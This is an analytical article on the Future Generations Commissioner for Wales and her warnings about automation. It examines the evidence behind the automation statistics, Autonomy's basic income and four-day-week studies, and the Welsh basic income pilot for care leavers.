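# The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales on automation, work and basic income

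## The office and its warnings about automation and skills, 2016 to 2021

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is an independent statutory adviser who speaks for people not yet born, a post created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 ("the Act"). Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to January 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her that March. The commissioner's remit covers all of Welsh public life, from health to climate. From early in her term, Howe warned that automation would change how people in Wales work and that public bodies were not preparing for it. By 2020 she was recommending a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a requirement to work, as part of the response. How well automation supports the case for UBI depends on the evidence behind her early warnings.

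### The Act and the commissioner's powers

Under the Act, public bodies must pursue seven well-being goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. They must also follow five "ways of working": think long term, prevent problems, integrate their objectives, collaborate, and involve the people a decision affects. These duties apply to the Welsh Ministers, local councils, health boards, fire and national park authorities, and national institutions such as the Arts Council of Wales. The Act does not cover private employers. Local bodies also plan together in Public Services Boards.

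The commissioner can advise these bodies, monitor how they set and meet their objectives, review their conduct and make recommendations. A body that receives a formal recommendation after a review must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same result. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot overturn decisions or fund programmes. Every five years, a year before each Senedd (Welsh Parliament) election, the commissioner publishes a Future Generations Report on progress and on what should happen next.

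The devolution settlement sets a second limit. Most social security and employment law is reserved to the UK Parliament, including the rules on Universal Credit, the minimum wage and redundancy. Parliament also controls National Insurance, VAT, corporation tax, and the allowances and thresholds of income tax. The Senedd can vary the Welsh rates of income tax and runs some smaller taxes. Education, training and business support are Welsh responsibilities, which helps to explain why the office's first responses to automation were about schools.

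### Early warnings and the case against exams

Others in Wales had already raised the subject. In November 2017 academics at the Wales Centre for Public Policy warned that many existing jobs could disappear and urged support for skills that are hard to automate, such as creativity and critical thinking, according to Cardiff University's *Welsh workers need to be equipped with new skills* (2017). In April 2018 Howe co-hosted an event at which the think tank Future Advocacy presented estimates of AI's effect on jobs in every Welsh constituency, which her office described in *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies*. BBC News' *Automation* reported the estimates as a forecast that one job in three in the worst-affected constituencies, and one in four in the least affected, would not be needed after the early 2030s. The TUC, in *Negotiating the Future of Work*, took Future Advocacy's work as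 a reminder of the scale of the threat but thought its numbers unreliable because the research considered the replacement of whole occupations.

The Welsh Government's *Wales 4.0*, published in September 2019, is a review of digital innovation by an expert panel led by Phil Brown, a Cardiff University professor who worked closely with Howe's office. Brown thought claims that up to half of all jobs would go within 10 to 20 years were exaggerated. He was just as critical of the view that better jobs would follow if workers retrained, as they had after earlier industrial revolutions. He expected technology to destroy some jobs and create others, but to have a larger effect on what work is like. His main worry was a shortage of well-paid jobs, which retraining would not fix, so he wanted Wales to review UBI "as a matter of some urgency". His case for the review was based on the effects of technology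 but did not depend on mass unemployment.

A month later Howe launched *Education Fit for the Future in Wales*, a discussion paper that Calvin Jones of Cardiff University's business school produced with her office. Wales was preparing a new school curriculum for 2022, with more weight on creativity and adaptability. Jones thought it a solid base, but pupils would still sit GCSEs, the subject exams taken at 16, which reward memory. He and Howe called GCSEs no longer fit for purpose. They wanted assessment throughout a course, more teachers, and lessons that schools would plan with businesses and charities. Education bodies welcomed the paper, though not every part of it. In the commissioner's announcement, *Our obsession with exams is failing to equip young people* (2019), the body preparing a consultation on new qualifications replied that there was still a strong case for qualifications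 at 16, because colleges and employers rely on them when choosing among applicants.

To show the urgency, Howe cited the World Economic Forum's 2018 forecast that, across 20 major economies, 75 million jobs would be displaced by 2022 and 133 million new roles could appear. Taken at face value, that net gain of 58 million supports a case for retraining but gives little support to predictions of the end of work. It is hard to establish whether the forecast came true, because employment statistics don't record which roles technology removed or created, and the pandemic disrupted labour markets halfway through the period. In 2023 the Forum expected a net loss of 14 million jobs over five years. In January 2025 it expected 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. The editions cover different groups of countries, but a forecast that changes between gain and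 loss twice in seven years is a weak basis for policy. Brown had already advised caution, comparing the Forum's predicted net gain of 4 per cent with McKinsey's 21 per cent.

### The skills chapter of the 2020 report

Howe made the fuller case in the skills chapter of *The Future Generations Report 2020*. She wrote that 46.4 per cent of Welsh jobs had a high potential for change due to automation, and that women held 65 per cent of them. She also wrote that existing technology could automate at least 30 per cent of the activities in about 60 per cent of all occupations. Immediately after that figure, she referred readers to another chapter's recommendations on a four-day week and UBI. She saw benefits too, writing that automating parts of a job could give public servants more time for human contact, and that remote work could help carers, disabled people and rural areas that lose their young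 people to the cities.

Howe mainly criticised the bodies that plan training. Three Regional Skills Partnerships, which influence almost £400 million of provision, were using current labour market data and employers' views. She found that their plans concentrated on present skills gaps and had little connection with the objectives of local public bodies. Councils were not doing much better. Caerphilly, for example, had adopted an objective on future skills, but public bodies tended to measure qualifications and rates of economic activity. She asked the Welsh Government to help the partnerships look further ahead and to carry out Brown's recommendations, including a national conversation on the future of work and a research "lab" to study technological trends.

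Howe proposed shifting education from qualifications and knowledge towards softer skills such as creativity, problem-solving and communication, partly because these were difficult to automate. AI systems now write, converse and solve research problems, so schools can no longer safely decide what to teach by what seems hard to automate. Howe also cited a 2018 report by the CBI, a business lobby group, in which 60 per cent of employers put broader skills among their three main considerations when recruiting school and college leavers, and she argued that education should prepare people for life as well as work. Her evidence that 90 per cent of young people thought teachers prepared them "for exams, not for life" was weak, because it came from an Instagram poll of 150 people run by two work experience students.

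The argument for lifelong learning was stronger. Adults in Wales successfully completed almost 57,000 learning activities in 2014/15 but only about 34,000 in 2018/19. Howe also noted that 81.5 per cent of the 2030 workforce had already left compulsory education. New exams at 16 could therefore reach fewer than one in five of those workers. She complained that Wales had a new curriculum for its schools but no equivalent vision for anyone older. She repeated the call to rethink GCSEs, and asked for narrative feedback and a clear separation between judging pupils and judging schools. She also suggested tax relief for firms that help to teach.

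All of this addresses the supply of skills, but better training does little for people whose skills already go unused. Brown had pointed out that about 40 per cent of workers in Wales were over-qualified, a share that had barely changed in a decade, and that graduates leave when they can't find suitable jobs.

### What the figures measure

The 46.4 per cent is an estimate of automation potential, meaning how far machines could do the tasks in a job. The Welsh Government review compares the two main ways researchers estimate this. In the occupational method, technical experts judge how difficult it would be to replace a worker such as a customer service agent, and their judgement applies to everyone with that job title. In the task method, researchers list the activities within each occupation and assess each one separately. The choice of method greatly affects the result. Carl Frey and Michael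 Osborne, using occupations, put 35 per cent of UK jobs at high risk, while Melanie Arntz and colleagues, using tasks, put 10 per cent at high risk.

The Welsh figure is an occupation-based estimate from *Managing automation* (2017), a discussion paper by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank. IPPR matched Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of each occupation's probability of computerisation to the UK Labour Force Survey for 2015–16. It then calculated the share of jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which was 44 per cent for the UK, 39 per cent for London and 46 per cent for Wales. The measure is blunt because it counts every job in an occupation scoring 0.71 but none in an occupation scoring 0.69.

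The 46.4 per cent is the same whether automation changes a job, removes it or never happens. Suppose a shop assistant works in an occupation above the line. The owner may install self-service tills and keep the assistant to advise customers and manage stock, or employ one assistant where there were two. The owner may also never buy the tills, because wages are low enough to make them a poor investment. Brown thought this last case important for a low-wage economy like Wales. IPPR itself warned that job losses were likely to be "substantially lower" than the headline figures, which leave out wages, investment and regulation. A potential of 46 per cent is therefore consistent with PwC's estimate, which Brown also reproduced, that AI would bring Wales a small net gain in jobs between 2017 and 2037.

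Howe's wording came from a later IPPR publication, *A 21st Century Skills System for Wales*, which Fawcett and Gunson wrote in 2019. They described the 46.4 per cent as jobs with high potential for change, and added that this did not mean around half of all jobs were at risk of vanishing. Howe kept the distinction between change and loss. But in one passage she called the same jobs "likely to change", which turns a technical possibility into a prediction. Brown's panel slipped further, in a chart that places IPPR's Welsh figure among percentages of "job loss". (The TUC also quotes a 46.4 per cent, which is a coincidence: it is Future Advocacy's estimate for manufacturing jobs that could be lost.)

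The accompanying 6.5 per cent is a share of all Welsh jobs, but Howe presented it as a share of the 46.4 per cent, which would make it only 3 per cent of jobs. Fawcett and Gunson calculated it separately, using Office for National Statistics (ONS) probabilities and a threshold of 0.66. They found 6.5 per cent of roles in Wales above that threshold, against 6.2 per cent across the UK. Their total of 130,000 such jobs looks too high given their other figures. They put Wales's 202,000 self-employed people at about 14 per cent of the workforce, which implies about 1.44 million workers, and 6.5 per cent of that is about 94,000.

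The figure for women also refers to this smaller group. Fawcett and Gunson found that women did 65.1 per cent of the jobs in the highest-risk 6.5 per cent, although they made up 48 per cent of workers. Howe applied the figure to the 46.4 per cent of jobs with high automation potential. If that were right, roughly 63 per cent of women's jobs in Wales would have high automation potential, against 31 per cent of men's. IPPR's UK figures on this broader measure were much closer together, at 46.8 per cent for women and 40.9 per cent for men. On the narrower measure, about 9 per cent of women's jobs in Wales are at highest risk, against 4 per cent of men's. The inequality is real, but it affects far fewer people than readers of the 2020 report would think.

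The 60 per cent figure comes from McKinsey's analysis of more than 2,000 work activities in over 800 occupations in the United States. It is a share of occupations, regardless of how many people work in each, so it cannot be read as a share of Welsh jobs. Howe left out McKinsey's related finding that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations.

Howe also predicted, without giving a source in the text, that 65 per cent of children entering primary school would do jobs that do not yet exist. Brown had looked for evidence that two-thirds of schoolchildren's future jobs were still to be invented, and reported the year before that he could find none. Howe made her prediction in the same chapter in which she urged ministers to implement his review. PwC had calculated that only 6 per cent of UK jobs in 2013 were of a kind that did not exist in 1990. In Wales, forecasters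 expected 91 per cent of job openings between 2014 and 2024 to come from people retiring or moving on. Nothing in the record supports a figure near 65 per cent. Nobody can disprove Howe's prediction yet, however, because a child who started school in 2020 may work until 2080, long enough for many new occupations to appear.

### From displacement to job redesign

By November 2021 the office was giving a more measured account. *Inequality in a Future Wales* (MacBride-Stewart and Parken, 2021), published jointly by the commissioner and Public Health Wales, examined whether changes in work, climate and population would widen inequality. The researchers did a rapid review of academic and policy literature, invited twelve equality and civil society organisations to online group discussions, and spoke individually to policymakers and academics. A member of the commissioner's staff attended the group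 discussions. This method suits a search for neglected concerns, but it produced no new estimate of how many Welsh jobs are exposed to automation. The researchers intended to test their proposals in a second phase.

They followed Brown on automation, arguing that policy should concentrate more on changing tasks and new types of job than on displacement, and that employers should redesign jobs together with the people who do them. They cited a Scottish case in which automating the filling of prescriptions reduced errors. It was part of a programme in which several employers retrained and redeployed staff. They also supported a proposal from the trade union Unison to make redeployment the default and give workers paid leave to retrain. One participant thought talk of the robots coming was "overstated" and saw the real problem as a mismatch of skills. Some of the earlier confusion remained,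 however. They reported 7 to 8 per cent of jobs in England as lost to automation, when the ONS had estimated that this share was at high risk of it.

MacBride-Stewart and Parken raised more specific equality concerns than the 2020 report had. Women held 16 per cent of posts as information technology and telecoms professionals in Wales, so growth in digital work could perpetuate existing inequalities. Access to remote work, which Howe had welcomed, varied by class. During the first lockdown most managers, professionals and office staff worked entirely from home, while more than four in five machine operators and labourers did no work at home. Wales also had the UK's lowest proportion of jobs that people could do from home. For women with children, home working had often meant more intense work and interruptions for home-schooling, and they feared that employers would favour staff they saw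 in the office when deciding promotions.

They heard arguments for and against UBI. Supporters said it would give people more autonomy, provide for those who could not find work or needed to retrain, and help women leave violent partners. Critics asked where the money would come from and whether an individual payment would weaken universal public services. A participant worried that disabled people could lose out if one flat sum replaced benefits that reflect their extra living costs. The authors also cited a concern that governments would attach conditions to the payment and pressure women to provide unpaid care. They still welcomed a trial, provided it paid individuals without testing household income. But basic income was not among their four areas for action on the future of work, which were representation in digital and green jobs, help for employers with job redesign, accessible training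 and business support, and a national strategy.

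## The campaign for a basic income trial and a shorter week, 2020 to 2022

Howe's call for a basic income began in her 2020 report as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, when she asked the Welsh Government to explore a pilot of a four-day week, "aligned with a universal basic income", to help the country "prepare for the future of work". *Welsh Government Policy Recommendations* lists the request among her office's top 20. In a separate entry on automation, Howe asked ministers to respond to it, and to ageing and climate change, in ways that reduce inequality. Even then, automation was only part of her case for a basic income. She presented the recommendation alongside figures on low pay and zero-hours contracts, and she envisioned people in Wales in 2050 using a basic income to spend more time on their interests, their health and their neighbourhoods.

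### The case changes with the pandemic

COVID-19 gave Howe a more pressing argument for UBI, which she called "an urgent need" in *Urgent Universal Basic Income, a four-day week and a well-being economy* (2020) that May. She said it would reduce poverty and inequality, support essential workers and volunteers, and ease the strain on households. She did not mention automation. The same month she suggested starting with creative workers, who in return would be encouraged to contribute ideas for the recovery. Because it was limited to one profession and came with an expectation, this payment would not have been universal or unconditional.

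In October she launched a feasibility study with Autonomy, a think tank specialising in the future of work. In *Future Generations Commissioner launches major study into basic income and shorter week* (2020), she gave more reasons than before: mass unemployment, unsteady earnings, mental health, pressure on the health service, crime, education, unpaid care and the climate.

Most of these reasons hold whether or not machines replace anyone. A regular payment would raise poor people's incomes whatever the cause of their poverty. It would also steady the finances of people whose employers cancel shifts at a day's notice, a problem that comes from their contracts rather than automation. The health argument is that money worries make people ill. The care argument is that society should support people who look after relatives or volunteer, and this argument gets stronger as the population ages.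 Howe also thought a basic income could help the climate by breaking the link between work and consumption. The climate argument is more speculative, because people with more money may buy more.

Automation could cause unemployment, as the pandemic did in 2020, when the Welsh redundancy rate more than doubled in a year. A basic income would help people who lose their jobs for either reason. But in an emergency people need money within weeks, and Howe was asking for a trial that would take years to run and evaluate.

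Howe raised automation again in March 2021, when she was pressing the parties to promise a pilot before that May's Senedd election. In the commissioner's *Majority in Wales support a basic income trial* (2021), she first cited the welfare state's failure to end poverty and the growth of insecure work, then the threat of automation to some occupations. Her other arguments did not depend on automation.

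### Autonomy's two models

Howe expected the study's results in December 2020. They appeared in November 2021 as Frayne, Goodman and colleagues' *A Future Fit For Wales* (2021), six months after the Welsh Government had announced its own pilot.

The analysis relies mainly on a tax-benefit model adapted from one by Landman Economics. The model uses households from the 2018/19 Family Resources Survey, a government survey of incomes, with figures scaled up to 2020. It calculates each household's taxes, benefits and disposable income under the existing rules, and then again with a basic income. Comparing the two sets of results shows what the scheme would cost, who would gain and how many people would remain in poverty, defined as a household income below 60 per cent of the national median. The model takes earnings from the survey and, as described, does not adjust them for people working more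 or less because of the payment or the taxes that fund it.

Frayne and colleagues tested an "introductory" scheme, Model 1, and a more generous one, Model 2, meant as a long-term goal. The pilot they proposed has a third set of rates.

| Weekly payment before tax | Child | Adult aged 18 to 64 | Adult aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | £40 | £60 | £175 |
| Model 2 | £40 | £213 | £213 |
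| Proposed pilot | £120.48 | £213.59 | £195.90 |

In both models the payment is taxable and replaces only Child Benefit and the State Pension. It would not count as income for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, so an unemployed claimant would keep their full existing award and receive an extra £60 a week.

Under Model 1, overall poverty after housing costs falls from 23 to just under 12 per cent, a 50 per cent reduction. Child poverty falls by 64 per cent, to just under 10 per cent, and pensioner poverty by 61 per cent, to 9 per cent. Poverty among working-age adults falls less, by 41 per cent. The pensioner result is less certain than the child result because the model starts with 23 per cent of pensioners in poverty, while the official rate that Frayne and colleagues quote is 19 per cent.

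Model 2 reduces overall poverty to under 2 per cent, at a net cost of £19.4 billion a year. However, Frayne and colleagues modelled no tax rises to pay for it, so the result shows what would happen if the money came from outside Wales. It can't be compared directly with the result for Model 1, where the poverty figures allow for higher taxes.

### Who would pay for Model 1

The summary gives a net cost of around £6 billion a year, but the detailed calculation gives £6.8 billion. Frayne and colleagues start from a gross cost of £13 billion and subtract £4.4 billion for the State Pension, £0.5 billion for Child Benefit, and £1.4 billion that recipients would pay back in income tax and National Insurance on the basic income.

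In the main funding scenario, the rest of the money is raised within Wales. Changes to income tax bring in £3.3 billion and changes to National Insurance £3.8 billion, including the tax on the basic income payment. A new annual tax on wealth above £750,000 adds £1.3 billion. Average incomes rise in each of the eight poorest tenths of the population, while 94 per cent of people in the richest tenth are worse off.

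Some people on ordinary wages would lose too. National Insurance would rise from 12 to 16 per cent on most earnings, with a new 12 per cent charge on the first £183 a week. Income tax would rise from 20 to 36 per cent on income between £25,000 and £42,500. Together, the two taxes would take 52p of each extra pound a worker earned in that band, up from 32p. A single person on the Welsh full-time median wage, about £28,000, would receive a basic income of £3,120 a year, which Frayne and colleagues describe as an 11 per cent increase before tax. But on their published tax bands, this person would pay almost £4,000 more in tax and National Insurance and end up roughly £850 a year worse off.

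Wales controls only its own rates of income tax among these measures, and a Welsh wealth tax would need the UK's agreement. Frayne and colleagues say their scenario assumes much more devolution. They offer alternatives in which the UK pays the whole net cost, or contributes £1 billion so that Welsh taxes rise less.

They also propose a Welsh Future Fund, an investment fund whose returns would pay for the basic income. To cover Model 1 alone, it would need £78 billion at the start, about the size of Wales's annual GDP, and 20 years of growth at 4 per cent above inflation.

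### Automation in the study

Automation takes up about three pages of a roughly 200-page report, in a section on Wales's uncertain economic future. Like Brown, Frayne and colleagues doubt that low-wage employers will buy labour-saving machines, and they add that the UK invests little in research and development. They still expect disruption, especially in shops, hotels and restaurants, where the pandemic had already eliminated many jobs.

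Their own analysis is a chart of nine broad occupational groups in Wales. They mark six as at high risk of automation, because the ONS classed at least half the jobs in each as "at risk". They call the chart a "low-resolution guide", and it is too coarse to support strong conclusions. If only 6.5 per cent of Welsh jobs are at high risk, as IPPR found, most jobs in six of the nine groups cannot be, so the chart presumably counts moderate risks as well.

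Frayne and colleagues suggest that a basic income could be a "vital cushion" for people in the affected occupations while they move into other work. This is a reasonable argument for income support during a transition, but it doesn't justify paying everyone else. The model also leaves out automation. Its poverty results describe households as they were before the pandemic and don't depend on whether employers in Wales automate further.

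Large-scale automation would also make the plan harder to fund. More than four-fifths of the new revenue comes from income tax and National Insurance, so it would shrink if many people lost their jobs, just as more of them came to depend on the payment. Frayne and colleagues note the long decline in labour's share of national income, which is an argument for taxing wealth more heavily. Even so, they plan to use only half of the £2.6 billion they think a wealth tax could raise in Wales.

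### The proposed pilot and the poll

Frayne and colleagues wanted the pilot to give 5,000 people in two communities, one urban and one rural, a basic income for 24 months. Everyone in each place would take part, including children and pensioners, so that researchers could look for effects on the community as well as on individuals. Comparison groups elsewhere would receive nothing. The payment rates come from the Minimum Income Standard, which is based on what members of the public agree everybody should be able to afford.

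Frayne and colleagues put the base cost at about £50 million, or £31 million if researchers reduce the payments to imitate income tax and National Insurance, excluding the evaluation. They give the £50 million as the cost of all 24 months, but their rates, applied to 5,000 people with the age mix of Wales, come to about £50 million a year, so the full trial would cost nearer £100 million. The commissioner's announcement of the study added to the confusion by describing a £50 million trial with 2,500 people and payments to adults from £60 a week.

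Howe could point to a poll by the company Survation, which found that 69 per cent of people in Wales would support a trial and 11 per cent would oppose it, with the rest neutral or unsure. Her office gave the sample as 1,039 people, while the charts in the Autonomy report give 1,049. Survation asked respondents to think about "the financial impact of the Coronavirus pandemic" and described a "regular, guaranteed, support payment to ensure that livelihoods are protected". The question did not mention cost or tax, or explain that people would receive the money whatever they earned. The answers are good evidence that people liked the idea of trying income protection in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that they supported a permanent UBI.

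In a separate question, 67 per cent supported higher taxes on "the very rich" to provide a basic standard of living. Survation did not ask about raising taxes on people earning £28,000, which Model 1 would also do.

### Feasibility and cost

Malcolm Torry, a visiting fellow at the University of Bath and treasurer of the Basic Income Earth Network, favours basic income. But he thought Autonomy's trial should not be called a pilot, because a pilot should test something a government could later introduce for everyone. Torry (2021), in *Feasibility Study*, was responding to an earlier Autonomy paper, published that June, which proposed the same number of people and the same rates. He read the £50 million as an annual cost, scaled it up to the Welsh population and got £31.7 billion a year, or 41 per cent of GDP.

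That overstates the net cost, because a national scheme would replace some benefits and recover some of the money in tax. Model 2 pays adults almost the same as the pilot, though it pays children much less, and its net cost is £19.4 billion. But Torry's conclusion still holds, because the total tax collected in Wales in 2018 was about £22 billion. The pilot would pay working-age adults more than three times the Model 1 rate, without the taxes that a national scheme would need. It could show how a generous payment affects people, but it would provide little evidence about the scheme that Frayne and colleagues considered affordable. They also had other purposes for the pilot, including building public support, and wrote that a decision to introduce a basic income need not depend entirely on the findings.

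Torry also modelled his own scheme, which pays most working-age adults £60 a week, the same as Model 1. He cut the income tax allowance to £2,334 and raised tax rates by three or four percentage points. The scheme almost pays for itself, but it reduces poverty after housing costs by only 13 per cent. One important reason the reduction is smaller is that Torry counts the basic income when calculating means-tested benefits, so many of the poorest households lose part of what they gain. Autonomy's scheme also pays more for children and redistributes much more from high earners. The two models use different years and assumptions, but this rough comparison suggests that the halving of poverty depends heavily on the tax and benefit rules around the payment.

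Frayne and colleagues say that critics who call a basic income too expensive are quoting its gross cost. Net cost does matter more, but £6.8 billion is already the net cost. Frayne and colleagues also expect poorer households to spend more, adding £600 million in purchases and £280 million in indirect taxes. Most of that tax would go to the UK Treasury, and the extra spending is hard to reconcile with Howe's hope that a basic income would loosen the link between work and consumption.

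### Work, health and the alternatives

On work incentives, Frayne and colleagues reply that main earners in past trials hardly changed their hours and second earners worked a little less. They also point out that the existing system discourages work, because claimants lose benefits as they earn. Howe often cited Finland, which paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. Recipients worked about six more days over a year than people on ordinary benefits, and reported better well-being. But everyone in the trial started out unemployed and nobody faced higher taxes to fund it, so the result can't show how a Welsh worker would respond to losing 52p of each extra pound. The Welsh pilot could not show this either, because even the version that imitates tax would base each person's deductions on the income they declared at the start.

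Autonomy's own workshops suggest that a generous payment would reduce some people's hours. Many participants said they would try to work less if they received £250 a week, especially those with caring responsibilities. A café manager bringing up a four-year-old alone said £250 would let her work only during school hours, while at £50 she would still have to work full time. Critics such as the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank, see lower employment as a drawback of the policy. Howe, who wanted a shorter working week and more recognition of care, would see the café manager's choice as a success. Evidence about hours can't settle that disagreement, but a scheme that relies on taxing earnings has to allow for the lost revenue.

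In *A basic income to improve population health and well-being in Wales?*, a review for Public Health Wales, Jones (2021) judged the real-world evidence on health "promising but inconclusive". An experiment in Manitoba in the 1970s reduced hospital admissions by 8.5 per cent. In Ontario, large majorities of recipients reported less stress and depression, but only 9.4 per cent of those approached replied to one of the surveys. Frayne and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which the effects on health and well-being were too small to distinguish from zero. Jones wanted longer trials, full economic modelling for Wales and a formal assessment of the effects on health. He was not entirely independent, since he had given Autonomy feedback on its early proposals.

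Jones also collected objections about fairness, including Anke Hassel's argument that the middle class would pay for a basic income without gaining from it, and would be unlikely to see that as just. Frayne and colleagues answer that higher taxes recover the money from rich recipients, and that people defend universal services such as the NHS because everyone can use them. Their answer addresses payments to the wealthy better than it addresses Hassel's point, given what Model 1 would do to a single person on the median wage.

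The reply on alternatives is the least developed. Frayne and colleagues say that a basic income should work alongside better housing, health care and education, and that opponents exaggerate the conflict between them. But £6.8 billion spent on one policy cannot be spent on another. Jones lists several alternatives, including universal basic services, which would provide essentials such as housing and food directly. Torry tested a much smaller change, raising Child Benefit by £10 a week and charging high earners more National Insurance. In that test, child poverty after housing costs falls by 6 per cent and no low-income household loses. The reduction is a tenth of that in Model 1, but the rest of the tax and benefit system stays the same.

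### The shorter working week

In February 2022, Autonomy published *A Future Fit for Wales: the roadmap to a shorter working week*, a study of the other half of Howe's 2020 recommendation. Autonomy estimated that a four-day week across the Welsh public sector would create 37,859 jobs and cost about £1 billion. Wales could try this more easily than Model 1, because devolved public employers can agree shorter hours with their staff without new powers over tax or benefits.

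The estimate assumes that employers hire people to cover the hours existing staff give up. Suppose four nurses each work five shifts a week, or 20 in total. If each moves to four shifts on the same pay, they cover 16, and the hospital needs a fifth nurse for the other four. The £1 billion comes to about £26,400 per new job, close to a full-time median wage, as expected if the money mainly pays for replacement staff.

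The assumption suits hospital wards better than offices. If office staff can do five days' work in four, the employer has no hours to replace, and both the cost and the number of new jobs fall. Supporters of a shorter week therefore can't claim both the full productivity gain and the full employment gain for the same post. The climate benefit is also uncertain. Howe's 2020 report cited a study in which working 10 per cent less would reduce people's carbon footprint by 14.6 per cent, but any saving that comes from earning and spending less would disappear if pay stayed the same.

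The Survation poll also asked about a shorter week, and gave respondents an argument on each side, including the risk of higher wage bills. A Welsh Government pilot was supported by 57 per cent and opposed by 17 per cent. Automation could make a four-day week cheaper by doing some of the fifth day's work, but employers would no longer need to hire anyone for the hours that machines cover.

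## The basic income pilot for care leavers, 2021 to 2026

Within a fortnight of the Senedd election in May 2021, Mark Drakeford's Labour government announced that Wales would pilot a basic income. Ministers soon chose care leavers, young people moving from local authority care into independent adult life. Howe had spent a year asking for a trial and welcomed this one, but she objected that a payment to a single group was not universal.

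### Drakeford's decision and Howe's response

Support for a trial had been growing before the 2021 Senedd election. In September 2020 the Senedd voted by 28 to 13 for a motion calling for one, according to the Senedd Petitions Committee's *A UBI Pilot for Wales* (2022). Twenty-five of the members elected in 2021 had signed a pledge drawn up by the campaign group UBI Lab Wales.

Drakeford also had a long personal interest in the subject. Thompson, in *Basic Income Pilot*, an analysis for the Institute of Welsh Affairs (IWA), notes that Drakeford was a social worker and then a professor of social policy, and that his doctoral thesis was about an interwar group that advocated a form of basic income. Drakeford argued that people on low incomes make decisions from day to day, and that a reliable income would free care leavers to plan further ahead. Thompson cites 2017 UK figures showing that 40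 per cent of care leavers aged 19 to 21 were not in education, work or training, compared with 13 per cent of their age group. He does not list automation among Drakeford's reasons.

In October 2021 Drakeford said the pilot would provide information about how a basic income could apply to other groups. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, later described a narrower purpose. Hutt (2025) wrote that the "policy driver" was to help care leavers make a good transition from local authority care, with basic income as the means.

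In *Wales’ commitment to a basic income proves it’s often the small countries*, Howe (2021) said she was delighted that Drakeford was "listening to the issues I've been raising", and named poverty, precarious work and well-being. In July, once ministers had begun to focus on care leavers, she and four other campaigners asked Drakeford for a "Care Leavers Plus" pilot that would add a representative sample of the whole population. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales published their letter with comments from supporters. Only one supporter raised automation. Lani Driver, a co-founder of UBI Lab Wrexham, expected software to take over her job.

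Campaigners also complained, in IWA's *Highlight on the UBI Debate (Part 1)* (2021), that the government was designing the policy "behind closed doors", without the Senedd members who had signed the pledge. A petition for a wider pilot collected 1,051 signatures, and Howe gave evidence about it on 29 November. According to the Senedd's *Petitions Committee* record (2021), she supported the care leavers pilot but wanted Autonomy's community-wide trial, so that researchers could compare the effects on older people, workers and the unemployed. She asked how ministers could learn enough from one small group to decide whether to go further.

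The committee largely agreed with her. It concluded that paying only care leavers "will tell us little about universal basic income" and asked ministers to consider a larger pilot. The ministers accepted all its recommendations at least in principle, according to the Senedd's *P-06-1224 Design a 'Care Leavers Plus' Universal Basic Income pilot* (2021). The number of recipients grew from the 250 then planned to 644, but all were care leavers.

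On 7 February 2022 Howe told another committee, "I won't call it a universal basic income, because it's not universal". In the same answer, recorded in the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2022), she listed the pilot among the policy changes that had followed her 2020 report. Nine days later ministers announced the scheme, and she said she hoped it would be a first step towards a full UBI. Her office's title for the statement, *Future Generations Commissioner’s response to Welsh Government’s UBI trial* (2022), used the term she had rejected in committee.

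Howe probably helped to make a pilot politically easier, but she did not get the design she wanted. She asked for a pilot a year before the government promised one, and her poll gave campaigners a useful figure. But several parties and groups wanted the same thing, and Thompson explains Drakeford's decision without mentioning Howe. The evidence that Drakeford was listening to her is her own statement.

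### Who qualified and what they received

*Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (Bezeczky, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) gives the eligibility rules. To qualify, a young person had to turn 18 between 1 July 2022 and 30 June 2023. A Welsh council also had to have looked after them for at least 13 weeks in total, starting after their 14th birthday and ending after their 16th. Those who had moved elsewhere could join if a Welsh council still supported them.

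The Welsh Government made the first payments in August 2022. Each recipient received payments for up to 24 months, starting the month after their 18th birthday. The payment was £1,600 a month, roughly what a full-time worker earned on the Real Living Wage, a voluntary hourly rate based on the cost of living. The government sent £320 of this to HM Revenue and Customs as tax and the remaining £1,280 to the recipient, who could choose to have part of it paid to their landlord. Recipients could work, study or do neither without losing the payment.

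The tax was 20 per cent of the whole amount, or £3,840 over a full tax year. The standard allowance exempts the first £12,570 of income, so a recipient with no other income would owe only about £1,330 and could claim the rest back.

The payment counted as income in means tests. Someone who would otherwise have received Universal Credit therefore gained only the difference between the two, unlike a claimant under Autonomy's Model 1. Ministers had promised that taking part would leave nobody worse off, and they offered an optional "better off" calculation before enrolment, but they did not control the means test for legal aid. Haines (2023), in *Young care leavers to be given support when universal basic income scheme*, reported that the UK Government had refused to exempt recipients from that test, a particular problem for those seeking asylum.

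Recipients kept the usual support for care leavers, including a personal adviser and exemption from council tax. Citizens Advice also offered them help with money. Take-up was 97 per cent, according to the Welsh Government's *Basic Income for Care Leavers in Wales pilot statistics*. Of the 644 recipients, 74 had come to the UK as unaccompanied children seeking asylum.

### The cost

Over 24 months, a recipient could get up to £38,400 before tax, or £30,720 after tax. For all 644 recipients, the maximum was £24.7 million, not counting the cost of advice and evaluation. About £4.9 million of that would go to HMRC before any rebates. Actual payments were probably a little lower, because eight people left early and 25 missed at least one month's payment through contact with the criminal justice system. The Welsh Government's final statistics don't include a spending total.

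Joel James, a Conservative member of the Senedd, said in October 2023 that the scheme would go about £5 million over budget, which is consistent with an original budget of around £20 million. He also said that making the scheme permanent and extending it to more care leavers would cost more than £500 million over ten years. At the pilot's rates and numbers, ten yearly groups would cost about £247 million, so reaching £500 million would require roughly twice as many recipients or much higher payments.

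Neither total allows for savings. Recipients who did not claim Universal Credit saved the UK Government money, but the Welsh Government paid for the pilot. A Welsh minister could therefore find the scheme expensive even if it were good value for the public sector as a whole.

### How researchers are measuring the effects

A team led by Cardiff University began the evaluation in November 2022 and will finish in 2027. The researchers want to know whether the payment changed recipients' lives, how people experienced it, how it worked alongside other support, and whether it was worth the money. They are measuring outcomes such as well-being, physical and mental health, financial security, involvement in the community, and access to education and work.

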